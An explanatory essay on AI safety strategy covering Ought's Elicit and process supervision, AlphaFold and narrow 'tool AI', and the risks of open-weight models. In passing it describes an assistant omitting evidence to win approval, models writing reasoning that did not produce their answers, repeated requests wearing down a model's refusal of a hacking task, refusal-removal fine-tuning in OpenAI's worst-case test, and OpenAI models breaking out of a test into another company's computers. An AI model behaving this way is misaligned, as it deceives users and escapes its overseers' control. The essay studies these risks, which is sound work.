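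Ought thought process supervision was safer because it left a system less room to earn a high score in the wrong way. Suppose a developer rewards a research assistant whenever readers find its reports convincing. The assistant may learn to leave out studies that complicate its conclusions, since readers are unlikely to notice the omission. A person supervising the selection of studies could notice and correct this. The same fault would matter far more in a system planning a country's defences.

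Process supervision also works when outcomes arrive too late to train on. A developer can't wait until 2050 to score a forecast for that year. Training on outcomes would require a quicker substitute, such as whether readers approve of the forecast, and that brings back the original problem. But supervisors can judge today whether the forecaster looked at relevant evidence and drew sensible conclusions from it.

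Ought also argued for establishing process-based systems early. Developers find it hard to change approaches once they have built their tools and habits around one, and Ought thought this was especially true of the outcome-based approach. It believed process-based systems were still ahead, because most software used machine learning only for small, separate jobs such as ranking search results. One reader doubted that software was the right comparison, because human brains also process information and seem to be mostly outcome-based and fairly inscrutable.

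### One question in four steps

Stuhlmüller, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as stuhlmueller, listed the kinds of steps Elicit breaks a scientific question into. To see how a user could check these steps, suppose someone asks whether creatine, a food supplement, improves memory in healthy adults.

1. Elicit suggests narrower questions, such as how much creatine people took and how old they were. The user can see whether an important one is missing.
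2. It searches for relevant papers. The user can look through the titles and discard a study of mice.
3. For each paper, a language model answers the narrower questions from the abstract. It might report that 40 adults took five grams a day for six weeks, and the user can compare this with the abstract itself.
4. A language model combines the separate answers into a summary. The user can check whether the summary follows from them.

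Developers can divide some steps further. To find out whether a trial used a placebo, one model could pick out the paragraph about the treatment, and another could read only that paragraph and answer yes or no.

Dividing a task into steps does not by itself make the answer more accurate. If each of the four steps is right 95 percent of the time, and mistakes are independent, all four are right only 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). If the user corrects four out of five mistakes at each step, each step is right 99 percent of the time, and the whole chain about 96 percent. This improvement comes entirely from the checking, so a user who reads only the summary does not benefit from it.

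Some mistakes are also much easier to catch than others. A user can easily spot a wrong number of participants by comparing it with the abstract. But a paper that the search missed doesn't appear anywhere, so the user could approve every later step and still get a misleading answer.

Even a well-divided system relies on language models whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Dividing the task limits what each model can do, since a model that sees one abstract and answers one question has little room to pursue a plan of its own. It is much less clear that this works for harder tasks. The search for a new proof, for example, may not be divisible into steps that someone else could approve one at a time. If a single model has to do most of the reasoning between two checks, the checks offer much less protection.

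### Why Ought built a product

Stuhlmüller gave two reasons for thinking Elicit contributed to alignment. One was that it tested whether developers could build powerful AI by dividing tasks into smaller ones. He thought this might be safer than training a whole system on results, provided it could "scale as well as end-to-end training". Developers are unlikely to adopt a safe method that gives much worse answers, so it is important to know how this method's answers compare with those from end-to-end training.

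A product is a demanding test of this, because a scientist with a deadline doesn't care how Elicit works and will leave if another tool does better. Building for real users also forced Ought to solve engineering problems that a small experiment could avoid, such as coordinating many calls to language models. Ought's post "AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders" argued that building products and testing ideas was among the best ways to have an impact on AI safety.

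Elicit's popularity is a poor measure of whether dividing tasks works. People may choose it for its convenient tables or because a colleague recommended it. A direct test would give the same questions to two systems built on the same language models, one that divides tasks and one that doesn't, and compare their answers. Researchers could run that test without selling anything, and the published result would be useful to the field even if the system that divides tasks gave worse answers.

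Stuhlmüller's other reason was that Elicit would make AI more helpful for questions whose answers are hard to score. Companies can easily train AI to get clicks or make money because they can measure both, but good policy advice is much harder to measure. He quoted Ajeya Cotra's argument that people should get as much help as possible with such questions from each generation of models, so that they would have the best available advisers when the next generation arrived. Ought therefore wanted AI to be more helpful for planning and long-term forecasting than for persuasion or military robotics.

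If Elicit had this effect, it would be differential progress whether or not its design was safer. But a tool for reviewing empirical studies is an indirect way to achieve it. Elicit can compare thousands of medical trials, but no such trials exist to help someone decide how to regulate superintelligence. Ought hoped to expand from literature reviews to a general assistant for reasoning about evidence and plans. The argument is considerably stronger for that assistant than for the product Ought had built.

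### Who gains most from a general research tool

A better research assistant can also help people build dangerous AI. A reader on the forum asked Stuhlmüller whether Elicit might speed up AI capabilities research more than safety research. The reader also worried that Elicit would make companies, militaries and governments more competent without making them more careful.

Stuhlmüller answered that Elicit would probably reduce the risk overall, even if it contributed something to capabilities, because it would help people think better about catastrophic risks and steer developers towards a safer way of building AI. He argued that if Elicit was useful enough to greatly speed up capabilities research, it should be very useful for safety research too. Ought would also concentrate on supporting safety researchers, though he admitted that it was "not doing this very well today". Given that focus,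 he would be surprised if Elicit helped capabilities much compared with tools and organisations that were deliberately advancing them.

He hoped that better reasoning would help careless users notice unintended consequences. Ought also favored more altruistic people when choosing whom to work with and give access to, and it monitored use to prevent misuse. The reader remained uneasy because powerful people rarely act even on dangers that others have predicted fairly well, such as pandemics.

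Stuhlmüller was right that a useful research tool should help both safety and capabilities research, but that doesn't show which gains more. Comparing Elicit with tools built to advance capabilities doesn't show this either, because Elicit's contribution to capabilities could be small and still outweigh its contribution to safety.

In the earlier example, dangerous systems arrive after 60 months and preparation takes 72, which leaves 12 months of exposure. If a tool makes all research 10 percent faster, dangerous systems arrive after 54.5 months, preparation takes 65.5, and exposure falls to 10.9. An equal gain for both fields therefore helps slightly. But if 24 of the 72 months of preparation are spent passing laws, which Elicit can't speed up, preparation takes 67.6 months and exposure rises to 13.1.

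Capabilities research also has delays. If half of the 60 months is spent waiting for models to train, the tool speeds up only the other half, and dangerous systems arrive after 57.3 months. If all the preparation is research, exposure falls to 8.2 months. So the answer depends partly on how much of each field's time is spent on reading and reasoning that Elicit can do. It also depends on who uses the tool, and a general product will by default serve whichever group has more people and money.

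Ought could have limited Elicit to safety and policy researchers. That would have strengthened the safety case but given up most of the direct benefit to science and most of the evidence about whether the product could compete. Stuhlmüller preferred a widely adopted product and promised to study its effects and change course if the harms turned out to exceed the benefits.

### The sale to a new company

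In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Most of the staff moved to the new company, also called Elicit. Data Phoenix reported that it raised $9 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Fifty Years.

Ought was a charity selling a product it had built with donated money to a company where most of its staff would work, and those staff would gain from a low price. Ought left the decision to Christiano and two other board members who had no conflicts of interest in the company, and an independent valuation helped them judge the price. Ought kept a stake in the company, Elicit. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years but might resume its work if Elicit made enough profit.

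The sale weakened Stuhlmüller's assurance on the forum that Ought, as a non-profit, had no obligation to make a commercially successful product and would pursue commercial success only as far as it served aligned reasoning. A public benefit corporation may weigh its mission against profit, but its investors still hope for a return, so it has less freedom than a non-profit to turn away paying customers because their research might be dangerous.

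The board defended the sale as a way to raise money and expand Elicit. It said it might be important to keep AI as good at helping people answer difficult questions as technology allowed. This fits Stuhlmüller's hope of giving people better advisers, but it may conflict with his other aim. If a system trained on results became better at answering questions, Elicit would have to use it to stay as advanced as possible, even if nobody could check its steps.

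Investors had little reason to pay for the early experiments with people, so Open Philanthropy's money probably made them possible, and the experiments have a good claim to be alignment research. The FTX Future Fund's $5 million is harder to defend as safety spending, because investors put almost twice as much into Elicit about 15 months later. They might not have paid in 2022, since the grant may have been what made the product attractive to them. After that investment, though, a donor who paid for ordinary product development would mostly have been covering costs that investors would otherwise have paid.

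### Users and developers

Ought counted about 1,500 monthly Elicit users in 2021, and by the time of the sale, the company counted more than 200,000. These are the makers' own figures. If Elicit saved each of those 200,000 users one hour a month, the total would equal the working time of about 1,250 full-time researchers, though time saved is worth much less if the answers are wrong.

User numbers don't measure Elicit's accuracy, because people who don't check its steps won't notice its mistakes. Ought published a guide to using Elicit responsibly, which covered where the tool didn't work. An outsider could test Elicit on finished reviews for which experts had searched the literature by hand, counting how many of the experts' studies it found and how many of the facts it extracted were correct. The number of missed studies would be especially informative, since ordinary users can't see those.

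The figures also do not separate safety researchers from other users. Elicit said its users worked at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, and at companies including OpenAI and the drug makers Genentech and Novartis. OpenAI employs both capabilities and safety researchers. This list suggests that Elicit is useful to science in general, but it does not show whether Elicit helped safety research more than capabilities research.

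Ought also hoped that other developers would adopt process supervision. OpenAI, at least, was still rewarding its models for good results in 2026. It also monitored their written reasoning, but this doesn't achieve the same thing, because a model can write out reasonable steps that didn't lead to its answer. In the creatine example, the model in the third step receives only one abstract, so the design limits what can influence its answer.

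To get that protection for a powerful system, a developer would have to divide the work in the same way and accept any loss of performance. Ought built Elicit partly to find out how large that loss would be. Since the sale, the company best placed to measure it has had commercial reasons for secrecy.

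## AlphaFold, a narrow scientific system given away free

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind, which made it, gave away the code for AlphaFold 2 and more than 200 million of its predictions. Ought justified Elicit partly as alignment research, but the case for AlphaFold rests only on its value to biology. That makes it a good test of how much a limited system can help people without making AI safer.

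### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. HIV, for example, needs a protein called a protease to replicate. Once researchers knew the protease's shape, they designed molecules that fit into it and block it. American regulators approved one of these, the drug saquinavir, in 1995.

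Scientists can cheaply read a protein's sequence from its gene, but finding its shape is slow and expensive. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that a single structure can take months or years of experiments and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers have published about 130,000 distinct structures, covering less than 0.1 percent of known proteins. A computer can't find the shape by trying every possibility, either. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and checking them at 10¹³ per second would take far longer than the age of the universe.

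AlphaFold relies on evidence from evolution instead. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the second version, which takes in a protein's sequence together with the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. If, for example, the amino acid at position 80 usually differs between species whenever the one at position 12 does, the two probably touch in the folded protein, so that a change in one requires a matching change in the other.

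The network estimates how each pair of positions is related and makes these estimates consistent. If position 12 is close to position 80, and 80 is close to 150, then 12 can't be far from 150. The network then places every amino acid in space and feeds the result back through itself several times to refine it. It outputs coordinates for every atom except hydrogen, with a confidence score for each amino acid. Mohnen and Gans (2026) note in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that the network learned from about 170,000 published structures, along with its own most confident predictions for other proteins.

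### How accurate it is

Every two years, a contest called CASP tests such programs on proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not yet published, so nobody can train a program on the answers. The main score, out of 100, roughly measures how much of the protein a program puts close enough to the right place. Until 2016, the winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90, the score the assessors had long treated as equivalent to an experimental result.

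AlphaFold 2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best program's was 2.8 ångströms. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had helped assess the contest, called the result astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

Later checks found limits to AlphaFold's predictions. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared them with experimental results. Among amino acids with very high confidence scores, about 10 percent were more than 2 ångströms from their measured positions. For scores between 70 and 80, the figure was 33 percent. A prediction typically differed from an experiment by 1.0 ångströms, compared with 0.6 between two experiments on the same protein. AlphaFold 2 also leaves out any drug or other small molecule attached to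 the protein, which may be what a drug designer needs to see. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend treating its predictions as very useful hypotheses and confirming important details by experiment.

### What researchers did with it

In July 2021, DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and 365,000 predictions, which covered almost every human protein. The predictions went into a free database that DeepMind runs with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL). A year later the database covered nearly all known proteins. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list 241 million structures for the sixth version. EMBL-EBI's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold Database* (2026) reports that the partners added millions of predicted pairs of proteins in March 2026. EMBL counts more than three million users in over 190 countries. A biologist can look up a prediction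 without owning the equipment to run the model, which removes one of the barriers that worried NLLB-200's developers.

Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, was studying how zebrafish sperm and eggs recognise each other. AlphaFold supplied the structure of a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. Pauli's team guessed that it joins two other proteins on the sperm to form a complex that recognises the egg, then confirmed this by experiment.

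Hill and Stein looked for a general effect of this kind. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and divided them by whether anyone had found their structure by experiment before AlphaFold's release. A prediction added little for the roughly 8 percent with a known structure but was new information for the rest, so a benefit from AlphaFold should appear as faster growth in research on the unsolved proteins. They compared growth rates because scientists had written many times more papers per solved protein than per unsolved one.

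Research on the unsolved proteins grew 16 to 25 percent more than research on the solved ones, depending on how papers that cover several proteins are counted. A figure of 22 percent would mean, for instance, that papers on solved proteins grew by 10 percent and papers on unsolved ones by 34 percent, since 1.34/1.10 is about 1.22. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021, and by 2024 papers on unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50 percent more often than papers on solved ones. This is good evidence that AlphaFold changed which proteins biologists study, but weaker evidence that they discovered more in total, because some of them may just have switched proteins.

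Three studies also examined whether AlphaFold affected how many structures scientists find by experiment. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analysed about 5 million papers, patents and other records for the Innovation Growth Lab, and Mohnen and Gans examined about 530,000 proteins. The results appear contradictory because the studies compared different things.

| Study | Comparison | Experimental structures |
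|---|---|---|
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 and others in structural biology | 45 to 49 percent more |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence throughout and proteins that it doesn't | 41 percent more |
| Hill and Stein | All structures before and after July 2021 | Almost no change |

Productive researchers may adopt new tools sooner, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson concede that they can't fully separate this from any effect of AlphaFold. Experiments can also shift from other proteins to well-predicted ones, leaving the total unchanged. So the large percentages don't show that the field as a whole became 40 percent more productive.

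AlphaFold made some experiments easier. Crystallographers often work out a new protein structure by starting from a similar known one. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a test on 215 structures for which this shortcut had probably failed, and AlphaFold's predictions worked as the starting point for 208 of them.

Mohnen and Gans also found that the extra experiments were mostly on proteins that already had a solved structure, while first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. This is a possible downside because future AI systems will learn from these experiments, so they may get more detail about familiar proteins and less data on unfamiliar ones. Hill and Stein found that attention spread to neglected proteins, but they counted papers about what proteins do, so both findings can be right. Both studies are recent working papers.

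### Use and proven medical benefit

After CASP14, Lupas predicted that AlphaFold would change medicine. Hill and Stein looked for an early sign of this in published laboratory tests of whether possible drugs bind to particular proteins. They found no increase in tests on proteins with newly predicted shapes in the three years after the release. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many such tests private. A company also can't tell from a protein's shape alone whether blocking it would help a patient. Biologists have to establish that first, and they did publish more papers linking these proteins to disease.

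Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold as to cite other structural biology papers. Google DeepMind (2025) repeats this figure in its account of AlphaFold's impact. However, researchers and laboratories that built on AlphaFold saw no significant increase in clinical citations of their work. Google DeepMind supported the study, but Innovation Growth Lab kept full control of it, according to the lab's *Impacts of AI in science*. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes the results for patents, clinical articles and disease research as "moderate and mixed".

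Citations also don't show that patients have benefited. New drugs usually take 10 to 15 years to develop, so a database from 2021 could hardly have led to one yet. The benefit to patients is therefore plausible but unproven, though the benefit to basic research is already well supported and, for a free product, very large.

AlphaFold doesn't make advanced AI easier to control. It probably didn't bring dangerous AI much closer either, since it borrowed methods from language models more than it contributed to them. Its success, including a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, may have attracted money and talent to AI, but nobody has measured that effect.

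### Limits on sharing

According to Hill and Stein, AlphaFold's makers left viral proteins out of the database for safety reasons. The code was public, so a competent user could still run it on a viral protein. The omission therefore made misuse only slightly less convenient, and it also inconvenienced people studying viruses for good reasons.

Google DeepMind put tighter limits on AlphaFold 3. The model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules, which makes it more useful for designing medicines. The company described it in a paper in May 2024 but withheld the code, and researchers could use the model only through a restricted website for non-commercial work. Many scientists objected that they couldn't properly check the results or adapt the program. The company released the code for academic use that November. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, develops drugs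 with AI, so Google DeepMind had a commercial reason to withhold the code as well as any safety reason.

Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of a vast range of organisms, took a different approach in 2025. Its developers published the weights but left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. If a model is only trained to refuse certain requests, someone with the weights can often remove the refusals. Knowledge the model never acquired is harder to add, though a skilled team with suitable data might still train it in. The omission also makes Evo 2 less useful for research on those viruses.

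### Why a narrow system can be dangerous

These precautions make sense because a biological model with no aims of its own can still contribute to a disaster if its user supplies the aim. Much of the knowledge that helps people make medicines could also help them cause disease. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that an expert who wanted to create a new biological weapon would need a model with strong biological abilities, not AGI. It predicts that the first society-wide AI risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the others.

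Making a weapon from a predicted protein shape would also take materials, equipment and practical skill, and experiments often fail. These obstacles slow misuse just as they slow drug development. But they offer the least protection against a well-equipped expert, who is also best able to use a specialised model. A model that predicts the shapes of natural proteins probably adds little to such an expert's abilities, but one that could reliably design dangerous new organisms would add a great deal and would no longer count as limited. Developers therefore have to assess what a biological model can do before they publish it.

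### A world of AI services

If narrow systems can be this useful, perhaps people could get most of what they want from AI without building a superintelligent agent. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before AlphaFold 2 existed. He objected that people usually imagined advanced AI as a single mind with goals, while developers were building systems that perform particular tasks. He expected such systems to eventually provide nearly every service people might want.

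One of the services would develop new ones. If a hospital needed to forecast demand for beds, it could ask a development service to train and test a program that did only that. The whole collection could therefore handle almost any task, even though no single system pursued broad goals. Drexler thought AI could even speed up AI research this way, using many specialised tools, with people guiding the work.

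Drexler concluded that general agents would add no compelling value. Companies have since seen commercial value in them, and by 2026 OpenAI and its rivals were building models that carry out long tasks on their own. His argument still works as advice about what to build, but he did not claim that following it would remove the danger. He warned that advanced services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to create. A service that can develop anything could also develop an agent for anyone who asked, so someone would have to control what people may ask for.

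### The Tool AI proposal

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to provide that control. In 2025 he proposed a ban on superintelligence and on AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls what remains "Tool AI" and discusses it in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is general but weak, and AlphaGo is highly intelligent but narrow. He would also allow systems with two of the three properties, though he thinks they need much more careful management.

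Tool AI must also remain under meaningful human control. People should make the important decisions, and any system that acts on its own should come with a guarantee that states its chance of failure and justifies that figure. Aguirre hopes that developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as always allowing a person to shut it down. Programmers can write such proofs for short programs and simple properties, but nobody can yet do so for a large AI model.

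He argues that people would lose surprisingly little. Scientists already exist, so AI can give them better instruments without replacing them. One of his examples is AlphaFold, which he estimates took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power GPT-4 required. He admits that cures for some diseases would come later, and he considers this a real loss. But he favors waiting because people can still build general AI once they know how to make it safe, and they can't undo a fatal mistake. This argument is weaker for someone who will die of a disease before then.

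Because people can remove a published model's safeguards, Aguirre would restrict what developers may publish, much as governments restrict information about nuclear weapons. He also doubts that open models would do much to spread power. His proposal therefore supports building limited systems more than sharing them.

### Can tools remove the danger?

Critics of such plans argue that an AI system strong enough to protect the world from superintelligence would itself be dangerous. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses a plan to have an AI persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI. Although the AI would only talk, it would need to understand people in detail and plan around their reactions to be able to persuade almost anyone, and it could use the same abilities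 against its operators.

A program that only proves mathematical theorems would be much safer. But nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop someone else from building superintelligence. If governments allowed people to build only theorem provers, the protection would come entirely from the rule and its enforcement. The same is true of AlphaFold, since no protein structure can stop a reckless developer from building superintelligence.

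Aguirre can accept all of this because he relies on a ban to remove the danger. Tools reduce what people give up under the ban. If general AI would bring benefits worth *B* a year, and tools could supply a share *s* of them, people would give up (1 − *s*)*B* a year. Raising the tools' share from half to nine tenths would cut the loss from half the benefits to one tenth, making the ban easier to defend to voters.

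The dispute is then partly about the size of *s*. *If Anyone Builds It* observes that the chess computer Deep Blue did not transform the economy, whereas ChatGPT made people expect a transformation, and suggests that this is because ChatGPT is more general. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can achieve far more than Deep Blue did. But it had unusual advantages, including a precisely defined problem, decades of public data and a fair test of success, none of which are available when managing a building project or handling a legal dispute.

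On the other hand, general AI may add less to tools than its promoters expect. Hill and Stein call clinical trials a formidable bottleneck, and even with a very capable general system, researchers would have to wait to see how patients respond to a new drug.

General models now also do much of the work that once needed separate programs. The translation models in Omnilingual MT began as a general language model, and a company may prefer one system to separate tools for translating, writing code and answering customers. Aguirre acknowledges that even driving a car, which sounds like a narrow task, requires wide knowledge of the world. Drexler answers that a system can know a great deal and still do only one job. Broad knowledge can make a translation system better without giving it other tasks. Aguirre likewise allows systems to be general as long as they are not also highly capable and autonomous.

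These replies are good for a system that its developer keeps and supervises, but weaker for a published one, because anyone with the weights of a translator built on a general model can train it for something else. The three properties are also hard to keep apart, since Aguirre notes that pushing hard on one tends to increase the others. He thought tools were probably manageable while they stayed comparable to the best systems of his day. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into another company's computers, so a government that adopted his proposal now might have to withdraw existing systems as well as prevent new ones.

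### Promoting tools as a substitute

Campaigning for an enforceable limit on superintelligence is AI safety work, because it aims to keep dangerous systems from being built and could plausibly help. Showing that limited AI tools can provide much of what people would give up under a limit can be part of that work, even if none of the tools makes AI safer. A voter who believes only superintelligence can cure cancer has a strong reason to oppose a limit, and good evidence to the contrary might change that voter's mind.

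Building another tool like AlphaFold isn't necessarily safety work. Without a limit on general AI, tools can add to it instead of replacing it. Google DeepMind kept developing general models after building AlphaFold, whose success gave it no reason to stop. A developer who wants safety funding for a new tool should explain which more dangerous system people would otherwise use, and why they would choose the tool instead.

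A donor could more easily justify paying for research on whether narrow tools can replace general agents. Researchers could give both the same scientific or office tasks, then compare the results, the costs and how often each system did something its users hadn't authorised. That would help show how much people would lose under a ban. A company selling general agents has little reason to pay for a study that might show its customers don't need its products.

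## Open-weight language models

A developer who publishes the weights of a general language model shares a much wider range of capabilities than Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold. One model can translate a letter, write software and answer questions about viruses, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published. By 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the strongest closed ones, so it is no longer safe to assume that an open-weight model is limited.

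### What a downloader can do

Customers use a hosted model by sending requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse or record a request, close a customer's account, or retire the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on any suitable computer, where the developer can do none of these things.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) traces both the benefits and the risks of open models to five differences from closed ones. More people can get the model, they can customise it more thoroughly, and they can run it without sending their data to anyone. The developer can't withdraw it and usually can't see how people use it. A hospital can therefore fine-tune an open model on patient records that it must keep private, but a fraudster can also fine-tune one on stolen emails without anyone noticing.

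Licences that limit who may use a model do little to prevent this. Meta tried to restrict access to its first LLaMA model in March 2023, but almost anyone could soon get the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much either. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers asked again until it agreed.

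The largest open models still need expensive hardware, but similar capabilities soon run on cheaper machines. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

### What users gain

Open models are often much cheaper to use than closed ones. AISI paired open and closed models with similar hacking ability and compared their costs on tasks that both always solved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The gap was smaller for a stronger pair, in which Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other companies may charge more or less to host the same open models. People who download a model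 also avoid the cost of training one. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices.

Privacy matters most to organisations such as hospitals and banks, which may not be allowed to send their records to an outside company. Researchers benefit too, because they need a model's weights to examine its inner workings. Yao and colleagues could compare sycophancy at successive stages of training only because developers had published a version from each stage. Developers of closed models also regularly retire old ones, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments on them. But some questions, such as where a model's biases came from, require the training data as well, which most developers of open models don't release.

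Users also gain independence from a few American companies, because a model they have downloaded keeps working if a company withdraws its hosted models. In June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, the US Commerce Department sent an unpublished letter ordering Anthropic to cut off foreigners from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. Anthropic couldn't easily screen its users, so it took both models offline for everyone, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but only approved American institutions could use Mythos 5.

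The episode probably wasn't the main reason people were switching to open models. Dawn reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in June. The Commerce Department sent its letter on 12 June, so most of that decline must have other causes, most obviously price.

The independence is also incomplete because Chinese companies make nearly all of the up-to-date open language models, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out. A business that switches to one of these models can keep using its copy forever, but depends on a few Chinese companies, and on their government, for a better model.

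### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment of a release's marginal risk into six steps. Suppose the worry is spear phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails tailored to particular people.

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone fraudster and a government agency would use a model differently.
2. Find out how much of this harm happens without open models. Criminals already write such emails by hand.
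3. Examine the existing defences. Email filters catch many fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm that gets past those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could strengthen the defences, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will become cheaper or more capable.

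They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six didn't complete all of them. Those six may still have been right to warn of danger, but they didn't show that open models increased it.

The method doesn't always support release. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular person, the model may run on a phone, and new defences are hard to devise. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could run the same searches first. Here they assumed that defenders would continue to have the better tools.

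They also explain that the method doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They deliberately excluded scenarios in which an AI system itself takes control, which are the main concern of many people who fund AI safety.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI applied this kind of reasoning in August 2025, before releasing two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the finished model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered this inadequate because an attacker can retrain the model. So they tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could by retraining it themselves.

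They imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. They then trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

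The biology training worked to some extent. The retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an existing open model. OpenAI had rated o3 below the "High" level for biology under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can give a novice real help in creating a known biological threat.

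The hacking training made little difference. Every model tested, including o3, failed all the simulated attacks on computer networks unless it received hints. Gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, weaknesses that have little to do with hacking. Developers were working hard to remove these weaknesses for commercial reasons, so the result was reassuring about gpt-oss but not about its successors.

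OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI then published the weights. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published enough about its method for others to criticise that method.

Wallace and colleagues list reasons why the tests could understate or overstate the risk. Their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a clever attacker might do better. But they didn't retrain the rival open models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also relied entirely on test scores to measure the added risk. Of the six steps, the study covers those on the attacker and the existing models thoroughly, but covers defences only briefly.

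Evo 2's developers left certain viruses out of its training data as a precaution, and a result from gpt-oss is relevant to how well this works. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biological collections. The model still did about as well in biology as the closed model o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. Halving the material on a subject evidently doesn't reduce a model's ability much, though removing the subject altogether might.

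### Many small steps

A series of releases can become dangerous even if each one adds little. Suppose a model that scores 80 on some test can give an attacker serious help, and the best open model scores 60. If each new release beats the last by 4 points, the fifth reaches 80. All five developers can truthfully say that their model was only slightly better than what was already available.

Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. In practice, a developer would need a fixed limit that applied regardless of what others had published. A less careful developer might still ignore the limit and cause the harm, but nobody could justify a release by pointing to the previous one.

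A comparison made at release can also go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections further, and proposes triggers for evaluating it again. Released weights can't be recalled, but defenders can use a new evaluation to learn what to prepare for.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model that answers written questions about viruses well may still be little help with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to attempt five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

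A random draw assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The only instruction participants received was safety training and a short course on using language models. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

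The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

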